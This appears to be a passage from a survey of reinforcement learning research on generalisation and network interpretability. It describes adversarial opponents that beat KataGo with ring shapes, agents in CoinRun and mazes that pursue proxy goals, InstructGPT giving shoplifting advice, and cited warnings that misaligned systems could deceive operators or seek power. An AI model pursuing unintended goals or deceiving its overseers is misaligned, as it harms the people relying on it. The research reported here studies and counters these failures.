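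Zhao also describes how planning agents can fail on changed tasks. Some generate situations to aim for, a few of which are impossible to reach, and most of these agents pursue the impossible targets anyway. Zhao added a component that rejects targets it estimates to be unreachable, which considerably improved several kinds of planning agent. A learned model can therefore help an agent adapt but also cause new mistakes.

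### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether these weaknesses persist in a system that plays far better than any human. They used KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learns from self-play and searches much as AlphaZero does. They kept the rules and the board the same but introduced an opponent that steers the game into positions KataGo rarely meets when it plays itself.

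In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. When KataGo's own stones form a large closed ring, it treats the ring as safe even when the opponent is close to capturing it. In games it loses this way, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The opponent was trained specifically to find weaknesses in KataGo, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. It loses to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million simulations per move, a search that can take over an hour on a good home computer.

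KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some training games, at first 0.08% of them, from positions with such rings. This worked against the original opponent, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a new network. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued this work by testing later networks and two new defences against adversarial opponents. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent to find a weakness and training the defender to resist it. Each opponent in the table was trained against the program it faced or a close relative of that program.

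| Program | Simulations per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after retraining | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Network without sliding filters | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defender learned to beat the opponents it had trained against, but new opponents then beat it with another version of the ring. These versions look only slightly different to a human player and are no harder to deal with. Retraining did make the programs harder to beat. One newly trained opponent won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which the December 2023 network gave away two stones for no benefit. The newest network they tested is from May 2024,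 so these figures may not hold for later versions.

KataGo has more built-in knowledge than AlphaZero. Its inputs include hand-made features, such as a map of stones vulnerable to a common type of capture, but these seem unlikely to have caused the flaw. The opponent trained against KataGo also won 3.5% of games against ELF OpenGo, an open re-creation of AlphaZero, and 6.1% against another program, Leela Zero. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program. Human players have since beaten both by exploiting the same weakness.

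The sliding filters were another possible cause. KataGo's developer had suggested that they lead the network to judge a group's safety from small local patterns, which might fail for a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, a type of network that doesn't use such filters, with an otherwise similar method. It reached the level of top human players but had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn about positions that neither side creates. This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it directly.

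### Training on a vast range of tasks

The Procgen results suggest that broader training produces broader skill. DeepMind took this much further with XLand, a simulated 3D space that generates both the worlds and the multiplayer games agents play in them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how successive generations of agents trained there by deep RL, without human demonstrations. Each generation first learned from the best agent of the previous one.

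The team judged agents by percentiles of their scores across many tasks, because an average can hide failures. An agent that scores 1 on 90% of tasks and 0 on the rest averages 0.9, but its score at the fifth percentile is 0. Unlike DQN, which trained a separate player for each of 49 games, the agents showed broad ability on tasks held back from training. They failed completely on only a small percentage of these tasks, which the team describes as impossible for humans too.

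DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, had to improve during the test. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), AdA and a group of people each had several trials at 30 hand-written tasks that were kept out of AdA's training. Both improved from trial to trial, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's, especially over the first few trials. "Human timescale" in the title therefore means a number of attempts similar to what people need.

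The curves comparing AdA with people show the median over 30 tasks, and on a minority of those tasks AdA, the people or both did not improve. One version of the comparison divides each player type's scores by its own maximum, which is fair for comparing speed of improvement but removes any difference in how well they finally played. AdA adapted quickly after long training on related tasks, much as the human players came with years of experience. Every held-out task belonged to the same simulated space as the training tasks, so the results don't show how either system would do in Breakout or with a real robot arm.

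### Interpreting success and failure

A successful test shows that a skill extends across the range of changes the researchers tried. An agent trained on 10,000 levels of one Procgen game can play new levels of that game, and the XLand agents can handle new XLand tasks. Both results show real generality, much broader in the second case, but neither supports claims about kinds of tasks that the test did not include. Even within a single game, worst-case performance can be far below typical performance, as it is for KataGo. A successful test also does not show what the agent will use the skill for, since an agent can play a changed game competently while pursuing the wrong goal.

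An agent's failure on a changed task doesn't establish that it lacks the relevant concept, because different causes can produce the same score. For example, a Breakout agent might fail when the paddle is placed higher on the screen than in training because it never had anything like a concept of a paddle. It could also have a concept that doesn't respond at the new height, or one that still works while the layers that choose the action rely on the old position.

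Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs learn easily. Yet Wang and colleagues had earlier compared KataGo's internal activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, with the ring intact on only one of them. Activity in a few channels of the network's 26th layer differed strongly between the two boards, and retraining on ring positions changed the same channels. So some of the network's activity does depend on the ring. That activity may cause the misjudgement, or it may carry correct information that later layers use badly. More games against KataGo would not settle which explanation is right, but inspecting the network might.

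## Tests of which goal was learned

Changing the task can also reveal goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues report what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of this.

Goal misgeneralisation can look similar to two other failures. An agent that loses its skill gets stuck or wanders about, and usually does little besides score badly. An agent with a wrongly written reward scores well for doing something its designers dislike, as the best Atari agents did in Tennis by not playing. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent scores badly on the same reward that trained it. Designers can notice this if they still compute the reward after training, but they can't detect a wrongly written reward this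 way.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They trained agents from pixels on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps.

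In all of these levels, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" lead to the same place and earn the same 10 points. As in the earlier example of the red ships, the reward does not favour either goal, and training for more steps or on more levels of the same kind would not change that. Which goal the agent learns depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training method, and perhaps on chance.

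The team then put the coin in random places the player could reach. The agents still ran, jumped and dodged well, but they generally went past the coin to the end of the level. This happened consistently in agents trained from different random starting weights.

Some coins lie on the way, so an agent also collects coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. Their agent, trained in the same way, got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that moved right with random jumps got it in 55.50%. Without this comparison, 59% might have looked like partial success at getting coins. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

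In CoinRun, the failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and randomizing more levels reduced it further. Randomizing 2% of the levels gave only a weak training signal, because an agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 2% of the available reward.

The agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, or value function, which estimates the return. On 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The team then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that it would stop there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had learned something like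 "go right", while the critic had learned something like "be at the end wall".

### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The team also trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese in the whole maze, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. This is somewhat surprising, because going to the corner was no longer a perfect strategy in training.

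In a second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on location to find it. In the test, the agent could go to a yellow gem or a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to it. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers meant the agent to seek the colour or the shape, which the reward did not distinguish.

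The third game has keys and chests. Each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent had to collect every key to earn the most reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

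Each case had a proxy goal, meaning one that fits the reward in training but not elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or offers more frequent feedback. Collecting keys offers more frequent feedback, because the agent comes across a key before it can open anything.

### Agents and devices

So far, "the agent pursues the corner" is a description by someone watching. Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test, which compares two explanations of the path that an agent takes. An "agent" in this sense acts to maximise some reward function R. A "device" d follows a fixed table of responses to what it observes. The test asks how probable the path τ (tau) is under each explanation:

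p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d)

The first sum is over possible reward functions, the second is over possible devices, and η (eta) is the prior plausibility of each one. A policy counts as misgeneralising its goal if its test reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

As a rough illustration, suppose an agent's goal is equally likely to be any of 400 squares, and a path follows the only direct route to one of them, past ten junctions with three exits each. If an agent with that goal would certainly take this route, the probability that an agent produces the path (p_agent) is about 1/400. A device with an arbitrary response at each junction would produce it with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. The path is therefore almost 150 times more probable if it came from an agent with one of these goals than if it came from such a device.

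The team tried the test on a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of more than 99.9% that paths to the goal's old location came from an agent, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. Both answers are right, but the researchers had scripted the paths themselves, and their devices could observe only the kind of square directly ahead. The result shows that the formula can separate clear cases, but not how it would classify the CoinRun agent, which might look much more like a device if the devices could be more complex.

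Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing sensible prior probabilities for the goals is hard and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. The division into agents and devices also fits some systems poorly, such as groups of agents. For their pixel-trained agents, they showed only that some plausible proxy goal explained the behaviour.

### A broader definition and more examples

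*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem without needing these calculations. A system misgeneralises its goal if, in a new setting, it has the abilities needed for the intended task but its behaviour fits some other task instead. It counts as having an ability if a little extra training or a suitable prompt can bring it out. The definition applies to any learning system, even one that does not represent a goal internally.

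| Task | In training | What changed | Behaviour after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | a partner shows the right order | the partner shows a wrong order | follows the partner and collects penalties |
| Collect apples and avoid monsters | games of 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | games of 200 steps | goes on collecting shields when the monsters are gone |
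| Chop trees, which regrow more slowly when few are left | the agent is too clumsy to use them up | the agent becomes skilled | chops down nearly all of them |
| Work out sums such as x + y − 3 | ten examples, all with two unknowns | no unknowns | asks a needless question first |

In the sphere task, the agent's observations included its past rewards, so it could in principle have noticed the penalties and looked for the right order itself, but it scored far worse than random play. When Shah and colleagues turned the image upside down instead, the agent got stuck, and its score fell much less. A competent agent with the wrong goal can therefore do more damage than an agent that has lost its skill.

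The apple-collecting agent never received a reward for picking up a shield, so its training data, unlike CoinRun's, contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. But the short games gave it little incentive to use that information. Agents trained on 100-step games did not have this problem.

The tree-chopping agent trains continuously, and its environment changes as it gets better at chopping. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave enough trees standing. In another version, where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent chopped down every tree.

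For the sums, Shah and colleagues gave the examples in a prompt to Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, and used no reinforcement learning. When given 6 + 2, Gopher first output a question about the value of 6.

They also discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Harmful questions were rare in training, so it may have learned simply to be informative. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. When rewards come from human judgements, it can be hard to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal from correct rewards or the rewards themselves were wrong.

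Shah and colleagues designed most of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. The sphere-visiting agent is an exception, because other researchers had built it for a different purpose.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Including a few unusual levels in training might teach the right goal, but designers may not know which ones are needed, and a small number may have too little influence. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) look for a training method that finds these levels and uses them more often.

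Ordinary RL maximises the average return over the training levels. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 mazes and elsewhere in the other ten, and the best possible return in every maze is 1. One policy always goes to the corner. Another always finds the cheese but takes a slightly slow route, so discounting reduces its return to 0.98.

| Policy | Return in the 990 usual mazes | Return in the 10 unusual mazes | Average return | Largest regret in any maze |
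|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese, slowly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The policy that ignores the cheese has the higher average. A perfect policy would beat it, but real training stops when the result is close to the best possible, as 0.99 is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy can count as nearly optimal if the share of levels that distinguish the goals is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

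Regret measures how far a policy falls short in a given level:

regret = best possible return in the level − the policy's return

Minimax regret training aims to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A second program, the adversary, chooses levels where the current policy has high regret. For the corner policy, these are the ten unusual mazes, so the policy has to train on them until it goes to the cheese. Choosing levels with the lowest return could waste training on mazes that no policy can solve, where the return is always 0. Regret on those mazes is also 0, so selecting for high regret does not favor them.

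The second theorem guarantees that a policy within some small distance of the best minimax regret is also within that distance of the best return, on any mix of levels it meets later. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, and it assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual ones. That assumption is demanding, because designers may well have written the wrong reward for a situation they never thought of.

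The team tested the idea in two cheese mazes and a version of keys and chests, where the agent received a grid with the objects already marked. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the agent learned the wrong goal in two of the games unless the right and wrong goals required different behavior in about 10% of the levels. In the third game, about 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

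The regret-based methods usually did better. When the cheese was normally in the corner, all of them learned the right goal when 1% of levels were unusual, and some did so with fewer. The best combination worked in all three games at every non-zero share of unusual levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. It used an adversary that also edited levels to make similar ones, and a separate program that calculated the best possible return exactly.

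Such a program is not available for most real tasks. The practical alternative is to treat the highest return the agent has achieved in a level as the best possible. If the agent has never done well in a level, the estimated regret is low and the adversary overlooks that level. This happened in keys and chests, where the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. The methods also failed when unusual levels were so rare that the adversary hardly ever found one. Edits that can turn a usual level into an unusual one solved this problem, even when the original mix had no unusual levels, but someone has to design edits that make the right kind of change.

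### Learning several possible rewards

Another approach is to list the possible goals when the training data fit more than one. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 CoinRun levels where the coin had been moved, and gave it no reward there. Their algorithm compared images from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two possible reward functions, one that matched reaching the right-hand end and one that matched getting the coin.

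An agent trained on the average of the two functions got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. When a person instead picked the right function after looking at one typical image for each, the result rose to 71.70%. The standard agent's 59.13% was less than four percentage points above the crude program's result, so this is a clear improvement.

Armstrong and colleagues claim to have solved the CoinRun problem, but this seems too strong because their best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, and the test covers only one game with two obvious candidate goals. A harder task could have many plausible goals, and a person could choose the right one only if the method included it among the candidates.

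### Feedback from a language model

A language model may encode the fact that a mouse is supposed to find cheese rather than corners. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo (2023) to supervise an agent in the cheese maze. They paused training after two-thirds of the steps and prompted the model to describe how the agent might fail in other settings. In 80% of the queries, the response included the fact that the cheese and its location always occurred together.

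The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, and GPT-4 compared pairs of the agent's paths. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences and used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes. The agent got better at finding moved cheese for seven of the ten sizes of training region. It did not improve when the cheese was always in one spot during training, because rewarding the agent for reaching the cheese still meant rewarding it for reaching the corner.

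GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, but it solved only 10% of the mazes itself. Nait El Barj and Sautory take this as a hopeful sign that a model can supervise a task it cannot do. Half of the test paths were successful, so the 77% should be compared with the 50% that guessing would give. GPT-4 also listed several other possible problems, such as larger mazes and moving walls, but the researchers followed up only the one they already knew about.

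### A policy written as a decision tree

All of these tests require someone to think of the right change to the task. If people could read the policy, they might find the problem without changing the task. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which choose an action through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Unlike earlier methods that trained a neural network and then approximated it with a tree, Marton's method trains the tree directly, so people can read the actual policy.

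Marton's example is a small grid where the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal square, neither of which moves during training. The agent solved the task every time, but its tree checked only for things like an empty square to the agent's left or lava in front of it. In effect, the agent followed the wall and avoided lava, and nothing in the tree made it look for the goal. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as one would expect from the tree. A new tree trained on random layouts did check for the goal.

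By the definitions above, this failure is closer to a loss of skill, because the agent did not competently pursue another goal. The example still shows that reading a policy can reveal a problem even when training scores are perfect. Reading the policy worked here because the tree was small and its inputs were already named objects. A tree that tested single pixels would be much harder to read.

### Goals left over from earlier training

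The experiments above mostly tested one agent and one pair of goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents from pixels to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents on a second object. The researchers tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

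Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between such pairs. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted its choices with this formula:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. An agent with circular preferences would not fit any set of scores. For pairs left out when fitting the scores, the formula correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.73% of the time, so the preferences were largely consistent.

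Goals learned in the first stage often persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both until the total reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red 2 and cross 2. A red plus sign is then already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to red and 1 to plus. The agent ends up valuing crosses at 2 and plus signs at 1, so it should choose a black cross over a black plus sign 73% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded plus signs.

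The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others. The researchers fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, and it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages fairly well. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the example suggests.

Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape over colour, whereas the maze agent of Langosco and colleagues followed colour, choosing the yellow gem over the diagonal line. Both teams used convolutional networks, so this type of network does not by itself determine which feature an agent follows. Brown and Young tested one architecture in one kind of maze and trained each agent only once.

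### A goal or just a habit

The CoinRun experiments give a lot of support to the objection that the agent has no goal, only a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. Such a habit would also carry the agent through a permeable wall. The crude program collected almost as many coins as the trained agent, and the trained agent kept jumping against a solid wall when there was nowhere left to go.

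The maze results are harder to explain this way. The method that generates these mazes normally leaves only one route between two squares, so the way to the top right corner often leads down or to the left for a while. An agent that only had a habit of moving up and right would get stuck at the first dead end. An agent that reaches the corner in mazes it has never seen must be responding to the layout, and assuming that it heads for the corner predicts its moves better than assuming it prefers some direction. The consistent choices that Brown and Young found also suggest more than a single habit, though a network could produce them through many learned reactions to shapes and colours.

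A useful behavioural test would block an agent's usual route or open a shortcut. An agent that represents a destination and can plan should find the new route, while one with only a habit should fail or carry on as before. Behaviour cannot fully determine which goal an agent learned, because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, so researchers have also changed the activity inside a maze agent to see where it then goes.

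Part of the safety concern is the same whether an agent has learned a goal or only a habit. The agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres would have collected the same penalties either way. Shah and colleagues can count this as goal misgeneralisation because their definition concerns only abilities and behaviour.

The answer matters more for predicting what a more capable system would do. A habit is dangerous mainly when the usual actions happen to cause harm. A system that searches for ways to reach a goal can also find harmful methods absent from its training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if such a system plans with a biased reward model, a more accurate world model can make things worse, because the system gets better at reaching the wrong goal. The paper extends this concern to policies without explicit planning, assuming that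 some of their learned representations function similarly to a reward model.

Langosco and colleagues also warn that capable systems with the wrong goal might seek power or deceive their operators. Either behavior would require something more flexible than a habit of moving right. None of their experiments gave an agent an opportunity to do either.

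## Inspection of trained networks

An agent's behaviour often fits more than one account of what it has learned, so researchers also examine the activity inside its network. They can record and change any number in the network, but finding out what the numbers represent is harder.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen concept from a network's activity. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activity of each unit by a weight and adds up the results:

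score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + b

Here z₁ and z₂ are the activities of two units, w₁ and w₂ are the weights the probe learns, and b is a constant. If the score is above 0, the probe classifies the concept as present. The network's own weights do not change.

Suppose a Breakout network has two units, A and B, that both output 1 when the ball is to the left of the paddle and 0 when it is to the right. A probe can always tell which side the ball is on from the sign of A − 0.5. Suppose also that the last layer gives "move left" a value of 2 × B and "move right" a value of 1. When the ball is on the left, the network chooses "move left" because its value is 2, but the unit the probe reads, A, has no influence on that choice.

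Researchers could reveal the difference with an intervention, in which they change the activity and check whether the behaviour changes too. If they set A to 0 while the ball is on the left, the paddle still moves left. If they set B to 0 instead, the value of "move left" drops to 0 and the paddle moves away from the ball.

A probe can also mislead if it calculates the ball's position itself instead of reading it from the network. The screen already contains the position, so a complex enough probe could calculate it from almost any activity that preserves the image. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network. Interventions can mislead too, because a large change may simply disrupt the network. Researchers can compare each intervention with a random change of the same size to see how much of the effect comes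 from disruption.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its network did not come from human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used linear probes to look for such concepts.

They defined a concept as a function that calculates a number from a position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Some concepts came from the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8, including material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They wrote 116 more. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), mentions forks, pins, contested files and pawn structures.

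The network has 20 main layers, each with 16,384 activation values. For every concept, the team trained a separate probe on each layer at many points in AlphaZero's training. They typically trained a probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. The probes could read many concepts with high but imperfect accuracy. Probes on the raw board or on the untrained network generally did much worse, so training had made the information easier to read.

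For many concepts, accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. Within the trained network, accuracy usually rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off.

McGrath and colleagues also tested how well the concepts predicted AlphaZero's own evaluation v, using this formula:

v ≈ tanh(w₁ × material + w₂ × mobility + ... + b)

The tanh function maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1. Material and space were the first concepts to receive a clear weight, after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became much more important from 32,000 steps onward. When the team used only the number of each type of piece, the weights after 128,000 steps were close to the piece values taught to beginners.

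Before seeing the other results, Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training and came to a similar conclusion. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude understanding of material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His agreement makes the order of learning more credible because he worked from the games and not from the probes.

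One concept, Stockfish's "imbalance" score, behaved like unit A in the Breakout example. Probes could recover this score, a correction to the simple count of material, from early layers but not from the last of the 20. It also had almost no weight in the formula for v, so the information apparently has little effect on the network's evaluation. This is not a causal test, because both the probes and the formula measure correlation, and the team did not change the network's activity to see whether its moves changed.

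Probe accuracy levelled off halfway through the network, so the listed concepts explain little of what the later layers add. Another method splits activity into recurring patterns without labels, and most of the patterns it found in later layers remain unexplained.

In 12 test positions, the probe for Stockfish's total score favoured White far more than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. Stockfish has separate code that follows exchanges to the end, so its evaluation function can ignore them. AlphaZero's network seems to include some of this look-ahead in its evaluation. A probe's low accuracy can therefore mean that the network has a somewhat different concept from the one the researchers wrote down.

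AlphaZero training runs that differed only in their random start also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. Of four networks trained with the same code and reward, two gave one reply a probability of at least 86%, and the other two gave the other reply at least 89%. Findings about one trained network may therefore not hold for another.

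### Teaching unfamiliar concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts they had defined beforehand. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, fairly close in strength, preferred different moves. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. For each position, the team looked for a set of weights v, with as few non-zero weights as possible, that satisfies this condition at every step of the lines:

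v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(inferior line)

The dot means multiplying each activity by its weight and summing the results, as in a probe. In effect, v describes something that the preferred line has more of. A second version reverses the inequality to cover plans that avoid something, and neither version requires a person to label the positions.

Most of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept each vector represented. The team trained an early version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same move as the final version in the relevant positions, on examples of the concept and then tested it on new ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a vector only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human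 games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates remained.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on three or four concepts each. They tried four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

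| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Their scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king. It then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster chose. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. Chess players know the individual ideas, but one grandmaster called their use here "not natural".

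The result is encouraging, but only four grandmasters took part, and each studied different concepts. Schut and colleagues mention that the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves, though players at this level do that anyway. The team also trained the student network on random positions to control for general improvement, but had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

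The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which also looks somewhat too small. Two concepts got worse and eight got better, and whole-number changes with that pattern and average would have a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would probably still be real, but much less certain.

The researchers admit that it is not obvious what the puzzles for a concept have in common, so a grandmaster may have learned to use a concept that nobody can yet put into words.

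### Reading plans in Sokoban

AlphaZero plans using search code that its designers wrote. Researchers have used the puzzle game Sokoban to study whether a network can learn to plan without such code. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid of walls and floor. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The network in these studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design from 2019. It has three layers with memory and runs all three layers three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 memory values for every square of the board. The network has no simulator or search procedure. It learns by RL from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, with a small penalty per step. Even so, it solves more levels when it gets extra passes before its first move. This looks like planning, though learned rules of thumb might also benefit from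 more computation.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Both facts concern the future, so the researchers could label the squares only after each game had finished.

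Each probe used only the 32 values for one square in one layer, but it did far better than a probe that received the same square of the board directly. Drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive passes, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked.

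The routes also became more accurate when the team held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes. During training, readable plans appeared at about the same time as the benefit from extra passes.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured how far ahead the plans reach. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The agent received a colour image in which each square was a single pixel and each kind of object had its own colour. Bush and colleagues used a board with the objects already marked. Finding the objects was easy in both cases, so the results are more about learning to plan than learning to see.

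### Changing the plans

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent acted on these plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's "never" weights to the memory values for squares on the short route, and its weights for the correct direction to the values at the start of the long route. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

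| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Same, random weights | Box takes the long route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, so disrupting the short route was sometimes enough. The probe's weights did much better in every layer, which is strong evidence that the agent uses the plans.

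The 200 levels were simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on difficult standard levels, where they tried to change the next relevant move. F1 in the table measures a probe's accuracy, counting both false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 100.

| What the probe reads | F1 | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
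| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, yet changing the activity it read hardly affected the agent. This is good evidence against assuming that a network uses any concept a probe can read from it. It does not prove that the network ignores the concept, because the team changed activity only at the current square, and activity elsewhere still fitted the old plan. Some of the box interventions also failed because they called for a push that would obviously ruin the level. The success rate for box interventions rose to 82.5% when the team counted an intervention as successful if any of the other directions worked without ruining the level.

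### Pacing in circles

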